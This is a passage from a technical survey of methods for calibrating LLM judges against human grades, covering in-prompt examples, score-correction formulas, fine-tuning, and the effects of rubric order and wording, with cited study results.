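The simplest method is to paste a few graded examples into the prompt before the reply to be judged. This doesn't change the model, and the developer can edit the examples at any time.

Papers differ in how they choose the examples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) uses up to three for each combination of language and criterion. It takes short examples first, rotates among the score levels, and uses fewer examples if the prompt grows too long. *InstaJudge* (Jang and Silavong, 2025) proposes "distribution-preserving few-shot sampling", which keeps the mix of grades in the prompt close to the mix in the data. The paper reports that it clearly beat existing judging libraries such as DeepEval.

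When violations are rare, random and balanced sets of examples both have drawbacks. If one reply in twenty breaks the rule, ten examples drawn at random will include no violations about 60% of the time. A set with equal numbers of violations and acceptable replies avoids this problem but suggests to the judge that half of all replies break the rule.

Developers can also pick examples that correct the judge's known mistakes. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two raters with surgical knowledge independently scored 30 pieces of feedback without seeing the judge's scores. When the raters agreed on a score and the judge had given a different one, the researchers added the case to the rubric as an example. Requiring agreement makes an example less likely to reflect one person's taste. Some systems instead retrieve examples for each reply, which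 a later section covers.

The mix and order of the examples can bias the verdict. Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured the label most common in the prompt (majority-label bias) and labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). If four of five dosing examples are violations, or the last one is, a judge with these biases will be too likely to call the next reply a violation. GPT-3 is far older than today's judges, so a developer should measure the effect on the current model by shuffling the examples and counting how many verdicts change.

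The model may not use the verdicts in the examples at all. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples still helped because they showed the model what the inputs looked like, which labels were available and how to format an answer. A judge that used examples only in this way would learn nothing from the human verdict on the borderline ibuprofen reply.

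Later experiments found that labels matter more than this suggests. Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples and found that large models tended to follow the swapped labels, while small models mostly answered as they had before. Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that labels in the prompt do affect predictions, but that examples could not fully override preferences the model had acquired in training. None of this work was about judging in particular. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes the evidence on judges as mixed, and notes that common practice still assumes they learn from the prompt. A developer can check whether a judge is using the human verdicts in its examples by reversing them and seeing whether the judge's own verdicts change.

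Examples have had mixed results with judges. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) found no significant improvement from examples in a pilot with GPT-3.5, while Mukherjee and colleagues found a clear gain for two of three models.

### Correcting a single score

The second way to use graded examples is to correct the judge's scores afterwards, without changing the prompt. The developer runs the judge on replies that people have already graded and fits a formula that predicts the human scores from the judge's scores. The developer then applies the formula to each new score the judge gives.

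*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests formulas that match the judge's range, or its mean and standard deviation, to those of the human grades. The second kind is an affine map, which multiplies the score by one number and adds another:

corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (score − judge mean)

For the harsh judge, the means are 3.6 and 2.6 and the standard deviations are equal, so the formula adds one.

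An affine map assumes the gap between grades 1 and 2 equals the gap between 4 and 5. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) avoids this by treating grades as ordered levels and matching percentiles, a technique from educational testing. If people give the lowest grade to 10% of replies, the lowest 10% of the judge's scores become that grade. The resulting map can have any increasing shape, not just a straight line.

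Matching the overall distribution doesn't guarantee that individual verdicts are right. The erratic judge uses each grade from 1 to 5 once, as the human graders do, so matching its range, mean and standard deviation, or percentiles to theirs would leave all its scores unchanged.

A correction also can't restore distinctions that the judge didn't make. If a judge gives a 4 both to replies that people graded 4 and to replies they graded 2, no formula based on that score alone can separate them. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) describes judges that give no negative verdicts on tasks where people's verdicts vary. Mapping the judges' labels to human labels with a small graded set still improved results significantly across 29 tasks.

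*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human grades. Correcting GPT-4.1's overall score cut its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, from 1.46 to 0.52 points, but its rank correlation with the human grades stayed at 0.60. The correction brought GPT-4.1's grades much closer to the human ones but didn't make it better at telling which summaries people preferred.

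### Fitting several criteria at once

A correction can change the order of replies if it uses more than one score per reply. Suppose a judge gives reply K a 5 for accuracy and a 1 for friendliness, and gives reply L a 3 and a 5. A plain average puts L ahead, 4 to 3. If the human grades in the examples imply that accuracy counts four times as much as friendliness, applying those weights to the same scores puts K ahead, 4.2 to 3.4.

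Some methods both reorder replies and adjust the scale of their scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) first fits a regression to the judge's scores on several traits, including their squares and products, which can change the order of the replies. It then sets the scale by applying an increasing map to match the distribution of human scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) adds features that might explain why a judge and people differ. For example, if a judge overrates long replies, a model that includes length can subtract the excess.

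Hashemi and colleagues went further and fitted a separate correction for each human rater. Their judge, GPT-3.5, answered nine questions about each conversation between a user and a technical support assistant. One question asked about overall satisfaction, and the others covered matters such as conciseness and citations. Instead of keeping only the chosen answers, the researchers fed the probabilities of all the possible answers into a small neural network. Each layer of the network combines weights shared by all raters with an adjustment for one rater:

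layer output = σ((shared weights + weights for rater *a*) × layer input)

Here σ is a function that lets the network learn curved relationships. The network outputs a probability for each grade that rater *a* might give, and the predicted score is the average of those grades, weighted by their probabilities. The network first trains on all nine questions and then on overall satisfaction alone.

The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that a pool of 24 raters gave to 250 simulated conversations. They then tested it on 223 conversations with real users, who rated their own conversations from 1 to 4.

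| Prediction of users' satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Same score, corrected for each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, same correction for everyone | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, corrected for each rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's own score predicted grades less accurately than guessing the average grade every time, which has a typical error of 0.82. Adding the other questions and the per-rater weights both helped a lot. But the raters in this dataset hardly agreed with one another. Kola and colleagues calculate an average rank correlation of 0.07 between pairs of raters. The per-rater weights help predict how a particular person will grade, but someone enforcing a policy needs one standard and still has to decide whose grades should define it.

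When the researchers also gave the network each user's real answers to the eight detailed questions, alongside the judge's probabilities, its correlation with satisfaction rose to 0.72. So the network could combine the answers well enough. The main limit was that GPT-3.5 predicted the individual answers poorly, which more graded examples of overall satisfaction would not have fixed.

### SAJA and its ablations

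Hashemi and colleagues' method needs a separate call for each question and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. SAJA makes one call to get a score from 1 to 5 on each of several criteria, then fits a small conventional model, such as a random forest, to the human grades. Training takes under a minute on an ordinary processor. Kola and colleagues compared SAJA with the judge's uncorrected overall score and with a correction of that score alone.

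| Test | Uncorrected | Overall score corrected | SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| SummEval, typical error | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| MT-Bench, accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| MT-Bench, AUC | n/a | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| LLM-Rubric data, accuracy | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| LLM-Rubric data, F1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, the judge predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and on the LLM-Rubric data it separates good conversations from bad ones. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and F1 combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive verdicts that are right. SAJA's improvement on SummEval is convincing because the ranking improves as well as the error. The other results are mixed, since correcting one score gave a better AUC than SAJA on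 MT-Bench, and the uncorrected judge was more accurate than SAJA on the LLM-Rubric data.

Kola and colleagues also ran several ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method to see how much it matters.

- Replacing broad criteria with more detailed ones raised SummEval's rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.74 and MT-Bench accuracy from 0.76 to 0.86.
- On the LLM-Rubric data, using only the judge's most likely answer to each question gave a rank correlation of 0.28. Using its two most likely answers gave 0.36, almost the same as the 0.37 from full probabilities.
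- Asking all the questions in one call rather than separately left the rank correlation at 0.28, though Pearson's correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.25.
- Qwen-9B, a small open model, reached a rank correlation of 0.70 on SummEval with SAJA. GPT-4.1 without correction had 0.60.

The MT-Bench gain depends heavily on the choice of fitted model. With detailed criteria, six types of model had accuracies from 0.62 to 0.86, and only two beat the uncorrected judge's 0.78. With broad criteria, none did. A developer who picked a model without checking it on separate graded cases could easily make the judge worse.

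The number of labels needed also varied between tasks. On SummEval, a fifth of the training data, about 250 summaries, gave a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the full set. On MT-Bench, a fifth of the data (up to about 400 pairs) gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.82 for the full set. Kola and colleagues say that a few hundred labels recover most of the benefit, which fits SummEval much better than MT-Bench.

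The fitted model can also flag uncertain cases for human review. On MT-Bench, SAJA's most confident verdicts covered 44% of the pairs and were 99.6% accurate. This is a promising way to save human effort, but the test set was so small that 99.6% accuracy means about one mistake.

### Training the judge on grades

Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights so that its verdicts move closer to those in a graded set. Kim and colleagues introduced a well-known judge of this kind, Prometheus, in 2023. It takes an instruction, a reply, a rubric that describes five score levels and a reference answer, then writes feedback followed by a score. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 replies covering about a thousand rubrics. On 45 further rubrics, its scores correlated at 0.90 with human graders' scores, about the same as GPT-4's 0.88.

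GPT-4 wrote the feedback and scores in Prometheus's training set, so the model learned GPT-4's standard, including any tendency to be harsh or lenient. A developer who wants a judge that grades like a particular group of people needs that group's grades. Training on many rubrics, however, teaches a judge to apply rubrics it has never seen. A judge fine-tuned on one policy lacks this practice and may learn only which replies that policy's graders tended to reject.

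Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of grades. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The model gives each reply a single number, its reward *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.73. Training adjusts the weights to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made. For each comparison, it minimizes the loss −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply), which is largest for confident wrong predictions.

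Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability at 0.73. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore rank replies without having a pass mark, so it has the same drawback for policy enforcement as a pairwise judge. To enforce a policy, the developer would have to collect verdicts on single replies to set a threshold, and this works only if the comparisons were about compliance and not general quality.

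### Agreement in the Geometry study

Mukherjee and colleagues used the same data to test examples in the prompt, score correction and fine-tuning, so their study is useful for comparing the three methods. They first had five uncalibrated models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, score 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had graded every answer.

The researchers express agreement as an angle as well as a correlation. They subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and treat the results as an arrow with one coordinate per answer. The angle between two arrows is arccos(|*r*|). The harsh judge is at 0° from the human grades, because subtracting the average removes any constant difference, and the erratic judge is at about 73°. Uncorrelated scores are at 90°.

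| Criterion | Judge with human | Human with human | Judge with judge | Judge's angle | Human's angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.530 | 60.7° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 75.4° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.349 | 73.1° | 63.8° |

The first three columns of figures are average correlations between individual raters. For the angles, the researchers held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. It is easier to correlate well with an average than with one rater. On task quality, comparing the judges with the average of all three raters would have raised their correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the human figure of 0.474, but the comparison would be unfair.

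The judges reached 88% of human agreement on task quality, which covers constraints that a rater can verify. They reached only 66% on hallucinations and 58% on linguistic acceptability, which asks how natural an answer sounds to a native speaker. As in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. The researchers rescaled each judge's scores to match the distribution of the human grades, but this didn't help, and the angles moved by at most 0.13°.

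### Whether examples improve the judgment itself

Mukherjee and colleagues ran the calibration experiments on a second benchmark of 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. People had graded each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Agreement was very low before training. The 14 judges had an average correlation of 0.093 with the human grades, compared with 0.180 with each other.

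The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 5,683 human grades of other answers. They also trained versions on 2,935 human preferences with direct preference optimization. This method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. The table shows how the best version of each type correlates with the human grades.

| Method | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 | Aya Expanse |
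|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| Up to three examples in the prompt | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 |
| Fine-tuning on grades | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| Fine-tuning on grades, then preferences | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples | 0.177 | n/a | n/a |
| Training on preferences, then examples in the prompt | 0.184 | n/a | n/a |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the spread of the judges' scores. Averaged over the three models, the spread rose from 0.32 to 1.07 times the human spread, while their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.129. Fine-tuning also did some harm that these averages don't show. After training on grades and preferences, the accuracy scores were spread more than twice as widely as the human ones, and the correlation for completeness fell from 0.134 to 0.079.

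Mukherjee and colleagues recommend combining training with examples in the prompt, because only the two methods that did both improved all four criteria. But they tested those methods only on Sarvam-M, and the untrained Sarvam-M did just as well overall with examples in its prompt, except that completeness did not improve. The examples seem to account for most of the gain. A version fine-tuned with one example per prompt scored 0.106, the same as with no calibration, but scored 0.177 when its prompt contained three examples.

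The study also tested whether correcting the scores could achieve the same gain. For two models trained on both grades and preferences, it fitted an affine map for each criterion on a varying number of human-graded items and measured the correlation on the remaining items.

| Graded items used for the map | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no map) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.044 | n/a |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
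| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

With fewer than about 40 items, the result was so unstable that its 95% interval included zero. Even with 160 items, Sarvam-M barely improved and Gemma 3 got slightly worse. This is roughly to be expected, because an increasing affine map cannot change the correlation within one criterion and can change the combined figure only by shifting the criteria relative to each other. The curve is therefore good evidence that a map fitted to a handful of examples can do harm, but it doesn't show how much a judge could learn from 160 examples by another method.

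The examples in the prompt improved the judgment a little. Rescaling the scores without reordering the answers could not have produced Sarvam-M's gain within each criterion, so the ranking of some answers must have changed. But a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in human grades, up from 1%. Most of the change in scores was unrelated to the human grades. Mukherjee and colleagues split each change into parts and found that movement towards the human ranking made up at most 3.5% of it. That figure understates the movement because it uses squared lengths, and 2% of a squared length corresponds to 14% of the length itself.

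Part of the problem may be that the graders valued things the rubric doesn't mention. In the cases the researchers examined, judges rewarded medical completeness, while people valued affordability and emotional reassurance. Three short examples are unlikely to convey all of these preferences. It is also unclear how much better any judge could do, because the health dataset merges its 15 annotators' grades into one set, so we can't tell how well they agreed.

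SAJA's results on SummEval are more encouraging, but the two studies are compatible. Fitting a formula to human grades can produce useful weights for the judge's scores on separate criteria if those scores contain the relevant information. They contain little of it when the judge misses what people care about, as it often seems to on the health questions.

### Labels and changes of standard

The methods differ greatly in how many human grades they need and how much work a developer has to repeat when the standard changes.

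| Method | Labels in these studies | After a change of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | At most 36 | Replace outdated examples |
| Correction of one score | More than 40, preferably over 80 | Regrade the set and refit |
| Correction using several criteria | 741 ratings for LLM-Rubric, typically 100 to 500 for SAJA | Regrade and refit, perhaps with a new criterion |
| Fine-tuning on grades | 5,683 | Regrade and retrain |
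| Training on preferences | 2,935 comparisons | Compare again and retrain |

The 36 examples consist of three for each of four criteria in three languages. They helped Sarvam-M more than fine-tuning on thousands of grades did, and helped Gemma 3 about as much, but fine-tuning was clearly better for Aya Expanse. LLM-Rubric's 741 ratings required about 6,700 answers, since raters answered nine questions for each one. Every method also needs separate graded replies for testing.

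Suppose the dosing policy changes so that the assistant may repeat a dose that the user's own doctor prescribed. If the judge has examples in its prompt, the developer removes any whose verdicts are now wrong and adds one or two about prescriptions. If it uses a fitted correction, people have to review the graded set and change the verdicts that no longer apply. If the judge's scores don't distinguish a prescribed dose from one the assistant made up, refitting won't help until the developer adds a criterion for that difference. A fine-tuned judge has to be trained again on the revised verdicts, because its weights encode the old rule.

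A fitted correction also becomes outdated when the judge model changes, even if the policy stays the same. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* warns that scores from a new model cannot be soundly compared with human scores or with those from earlier judges. The developer can keep the human grades but has to run the new judge on the same replies and fit the correction again.

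## How rubric wording and order change the verdict

When a developer edits a policy, the judge's verdicts should change only where the rule's meaning has changed. Replacing "recommend" with "advise" in the dosing rule should not change any verdict. Adding an exception for doses that the user's doctor prescribed should change the verdict on replies that repeat such a dose. A judge that ignored its rubric completely would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because neither edit would affect its verdicts.

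Tests of paraphrasing also need a baseline, because some judges change their scores even when the prompt stays the same. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) ran five current judges three times each on the same news summaries with the same rubric. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna gave different scores 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at a setting that removes most randomness. If Luna changes a quarter of its scores after a paraphrase, the paraphrase may have had no effect.

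### The order of levels and criteria

The order of the levels in a rubric affects the verdict, as does the order of the examples in a prompt. A criterion with five described levels is like a multiple-choice question, and the order of the options should make no difference. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* on six open-weight judges, which anyone can download and run. Each judge scored every item under ten orders of the five levels, and each level appeared twice in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the items were. The table shows the results on SummEval's news summaries.

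| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last, so no single layout suits every judge. Telling the judges to ignore the order or changing the randomness of their output made almost no difference. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list made the order bias about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third, more than any other change to the prompt.

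The bias also depends on the number of levels. For five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. With two levels, the Gemma judges chose their preferred position roughly 59% of the time instead of the 50% expected without bias. This is a concern for policy enforcement, where the verdict usually has two levels. But Xu and colleagues made their two-level rubrics by keeping two descriptions from five-level rubrics, so a middling reply may have fitted neither. Position probably matters less when the two options are "complies" and "violates", which together cover every reply.

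When one call scores several criteria, their order also affects the scores. The effect was significant in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion tested. On HANNA, a set of short stories with human grades, Qwen3.5-9B scored engagement 0.52 points above its own average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The largest shift, on SummEval, was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A developer can avoid this by making a separate call for each criterion.

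Averaging over several orders also helps. For 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the average over ten balanced orders correlated better with human grades than the average of ten runs in one order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, whereas repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%.

The order of the levels can also change which reply ranks first. The researchers ranked four replies to each prompt, first with the levels in one fixed order and then with scores averaged over the balanced orders. The top reply changed for between 15% and 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only reflect ties, because a fixed order mostly yields whole-number scores and several replies can share first place. Averaging over ten orders will usually separate them.

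### Paraphrases and locked rubrics

In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make a judge less sensitive to wording by having a language model interpret the rubric once, in advance. The model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, which the judge scores individually as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). It also writes rules for the evidence the judge must quote. The software then stores this specification with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and every call to the judge uses the same text.

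A fixed formula turns the judge's answers on each trait into a score:

score = 1 + (top level − 1) × (points / maximum points), rounded

Suppose an essay trait has five checklist items, each worth up to 2 points, and is scored on a scale from 1 to 6. If the judge answers 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the essay earns 8 of 10 points and scores 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. The software also checks whether each quotation the judge gives as evidence appears word for word in the essay. If too few do, it caps the score, so a judge can't use invented quotations to justify a high one.

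The last step, score alignment, uses human grades to correct the trait scores, through the regression and distribution matching described in the previous section. RULERS therefore combines the two formats, since the judge follows a rubric and graded examples are used to calibrate its scores.

The researchers tested three versions of each rubric: the original, one with the order reversed, and a paraphrase. GPT-4o-mini judged two sets of student essays and one set of summaries under each version. Under all three versions, RULERS agreed with people better than the competing methods did, and reversing the order hardly affected its agreement. Two of the competing methods, including the usual one of giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a score, lost much of their agreement when the order was reversed, especially on argumentative essays.

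The researchers tested only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, which is a small, old model. They compared weighted kappas, which can stay the same while scores on individual essays change. Score alignment can also hide an effect of wording. If a paraphrase lowers every score by one level, an alignment fitted to the new scores will raise them again. A paraphrase may also change the rubric's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "confusing and impossible to follow" becomes "incoherent and completely lacks readability", which is arguably harsher. A judge that gave the lowest score less often after that change might be applying the rubric correctly.

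Locking also improved agreement with human graders much less than the graded examples did. The table shows the weighted kappas when the researchers removed one part of RULERS at a time.

| Version | Argumentative essays | Summaries | English learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Without evidence checks | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
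| Without score alignment | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Alignment alone doesn't explain the results. Ordinary whole-rubric scores aligned with the same 200 graded examples reached a kappa of 0.54 on argumentative essays, compared with 0.71 for RULERS. With only 50 graded examples, however, RULERS did worse than the aligned whole-rubric scores on summaries, at 0.28 compared with 0.36. It also used over three times as many tokens per argumentative essay as ordinary scoring.

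Locking a specification fixes one interpretation of the rubric, even if it is wrong. The interpretation can also vary between attempts. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric into a checklist three times. It always produced 20 items and rarely invented unsupported ones, but for the summaries, the number of items that required a quoted sentence varied widely. Two teams that lock the same rubric could therefore end up with different checklists.

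Newer judges may handle paraphrased rubrics without such methods. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubrics of three benchmarks once, instructing it not to add new concepts. Their panel's agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each benchmark. The surrounding instructions had a larger effect. The panel's macro F1 was 0.062 lower with HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, than with a prompt that asked only for a score. A developer who tests only paraphrases of the criteria could miss this kind of effect.

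### Wording as a warning sign for single verdicts

A judge panel can agree well with people on average and still give a fragile verdict on a particular reply. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) help find such verdicts by checking how sensitive they are to the prompt. On two benchmarks, they asked five judges to choose the better of two replies under standard, strict and evidence-first instructions, each with the replies in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model of the judges' preferences in which each change of condition shifts a judge's log-odds of preferring one reply, log(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount for every pair of replies.

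The same shift in log-odds changes the probability most when the verdict is close. Adding 0.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but it raises 0.95 only to 0.97. The researchers combined this sensitivity with two measures of the judges' uncertainty and disagreement into a risk score that requires no human labels.

On LLMBar, a benchmark for instruction following, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 37.1% of all pairs but on only 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMEval², the error rate fell from 21.0% to 16.0%. The best of four simpler uncertainty measures gave error rates of 26.5% and 17.0%, so the improvement over existing methods was small. The test sets were also small, with only 83 and 40 pairs.

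The score combines the effects of changing the wording and swapping the order of the two replies, so these results don't show how much wording matters by itself. The strict instructions also change the standard rather than just rewording it. A stricter standard should usually leave the same reply ahead in a pairwise choice, but it could rightly turn a pass into a violation when the judge checks a single reply against a rule. To find compliance verdicts that depend on wording alone, a developer would need to reword the rule without changing its meaning.

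### Reversing the criterion

Verdicts should also change when the meaning of the rubric does. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) first tested how well a judge's verdicts can be predicted from the text of the criteria, without the conversation or the reply. They had a judge mark replies from four small models against HealthBench's criteria, then trained classifiers to make these predictions. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50. The judge was more likely to mark a criterion "unmet" if it was long or contained words such as "fail" and "not".

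This alone doesn't show that the wording caused the verdicts. If most replies omit a warning about the daily maximum, a classifier can learn that "Warns against exceeding the daily maximum" is usually unmet, even if the judge was right every time. To address this problem, the researchers ran two further experiments in which they changed only the reply or only the criterion.

In the first, a language model wrote one reply that met a criterion and one that didn't. The judge got both verdicts right for only 37.7% of 493 such pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each reply. It gave both replies the same verdict in 44.4% of pairs and reversed the verdicts in the remaining 17.8%.

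In the second experiment, the researchers kept each reply the same and reversed the criterion. They used about 1,000 replies from each of two models, Gemma and Llama.

| Outcome after reversing the criterion | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| The judge answered "met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| The judge answered "unmet" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

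When reversing the criterion did not reverse the verdict, the judge had nearly always called both versions unmet. This looks more like a tendency to answer "unmet" than continued use of the original criterion.

Some of these verdicts may have been correct. The strict reverse of "States the usual adult dose" is "Does not state the usual adult dose", and every reply meets exactly one of the two. But a language model asked to reverse the criterion might write "States a wrong adult dose". A reply that mentions no dose meets neither version, so "unmet" would be correct for both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but if they accepted some opposites like this as reversals, the true failure rate is lower than the rate in the table.

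The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also weak. It is a 2024 model with about seven billion parameters, and the researchers tested no stronger one. Mistral-7B, which wrote the test replies and the reversed criteria, was about the same size. The experiment is good evidence that developers should test whether a small judge follows a changed rule before trusting it to do so, but it doesn't show how often a large current judge would fail.

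Some newer judges have trouble with negated criteria. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested their judges on invented replies, using a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. One reply consisted entirely of a follow-up question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, two inexpensive models, both wrongly marked the criterion as met. Haiku's verdict contradicted its own correct explanation that the reply asked for information and should fail. Luna, which gave no explanation, passed the researchers' checks after they raised its reasoning effort from none to low.

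A rubric writer can avoid this problem by naming the fault directly, as in "Asks the user for more information", and giving it a negative weight. This change leaves the scores the same only if the scoring rule gives points for avoiding a fault.

### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

Disagreement between judges, which a later section examines for AI companies' behaviour specifications, might show a developer where a rubric is unclear. Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether rewriting the disputed clauses makes a panel of judges more accurate. Their procedure needs no human grades:

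1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into short clauses.
2. Five judges mark each clause as passed or failed on a fifth of the data.
3. Software selects the clauses on which the judges disagree most, up to half of each rubric and never more than five clauses.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the cases that split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the software attaches examples that all five judges passed or failed.

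The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored the rest of the data under six rubric conditions: the original, the original split into clauses, a one-pass rewrite, a published judging prompt, the version with disputed clauses clarified, and a control in which the editor clarified the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. The researchers included the control because adding detail anywhere in a rubric might make judges agree more. The experiment took 129,770 requests, and the researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests before it began.

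The table shows the effect of clarifying the disputed clauses. The first two columns of figures give differences in the judges' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column gives the change in the panel's agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and rank correlation for USR Topical-Chat.

| Benchmark | Judges with each other, compared with original | Judges with each other, compared with control | Judges with people, compared with original |
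|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The researchers had decided in advance to count a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only SummEval met this standard, with alpha rising from 0.577 to 0.646. The choice of clauses mattered there, since clarifying other clauses as a control had almost no effect on alpha. But the judges came no measurably closer to the expert graders, though the 95% interval for that change (−0.037 to +0.021) is consistent with a small gain or loss.

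The other two benchmarks are less informative. On HealthBench, the editor changed only five of 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the cases, so even a large improvement on them would have changed the overall figure very little. Agreement with people fell by 0.023, but the fall was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Clarifying the disputed clauses also gave slightly lower agreement with people than clarifying the control clauses on all three benchmarks. The differences ranged from 0.007 to 0.022, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero. Clearer clauses did not make every judge more consistent across repeated runs. On SummEval, Luna and Flash-Lite became more consistent, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 became less consistent. Opus 5.5 gave different scores in 11.3% of pairs of runs, up from 8.6%.

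The borderline dosing reply, with its remark about adults of the user's size, shows how judges can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose the human graders called the reply a violation, and two of five judges do too, while the other three pass it. Four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree. The editor then defines "recommend" as instructing the user to take a stated amount. Now all five judges pass the reply, so all ten pairs agree, but no judge matches the human graders.

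On another disputed clause, the editor may happen to choose the graders' reading. If three of the five judges matched the graders before the change and all five do afterwards, the two matches gained offset the two lost on the dosing reply. Across the two cases, five of the ten verdicts match the graders before and after the changes, while agreement between pairs of judges rises from 40% to 100%. Both clauses are clearer, but the editor had no way of knowing which reading the graders had in mind.

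The procedure may favour the judges' reading over the graders'. The editor belongs to the same model family as three of the five judges, so it may choose wording that those judges interpret the same way. It also attaches examples labelled with the judges' unanimous verdicts, which can be wrong because judges tend to make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found.

The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the SummEval result. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. For the dosing rule, the human verdict on the borderline reply would be enough to show that the editor's definition of "recommend" is too narrow.

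## What graded examples add to a rubric

A developer who has human verdicts on borderline replies can put them in the prompt next to the rubric, or use them to rewrite the rubric and leave them out of the prompt. The most direct way to see what examples add to the prompt is to have a judge score the same items under the same rubric with and without the examples.

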